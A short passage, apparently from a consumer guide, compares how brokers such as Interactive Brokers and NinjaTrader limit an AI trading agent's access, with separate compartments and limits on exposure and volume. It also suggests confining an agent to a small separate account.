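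No broker described above documents all of these controls. Interactive Brokers comes closest where Autonomous Trading is available, because it combines drafts in the main account with a separate compartment for the agent. NinjaTrader has built limits on exposure and volume that apply only to the agent's connection, but its test version works only with simulated money. At a broker with neither a separate compartment nor limits specific to the agent, a customer can keep $500 in a separate account, connect the agent only to that account, and place larger orders by hand.
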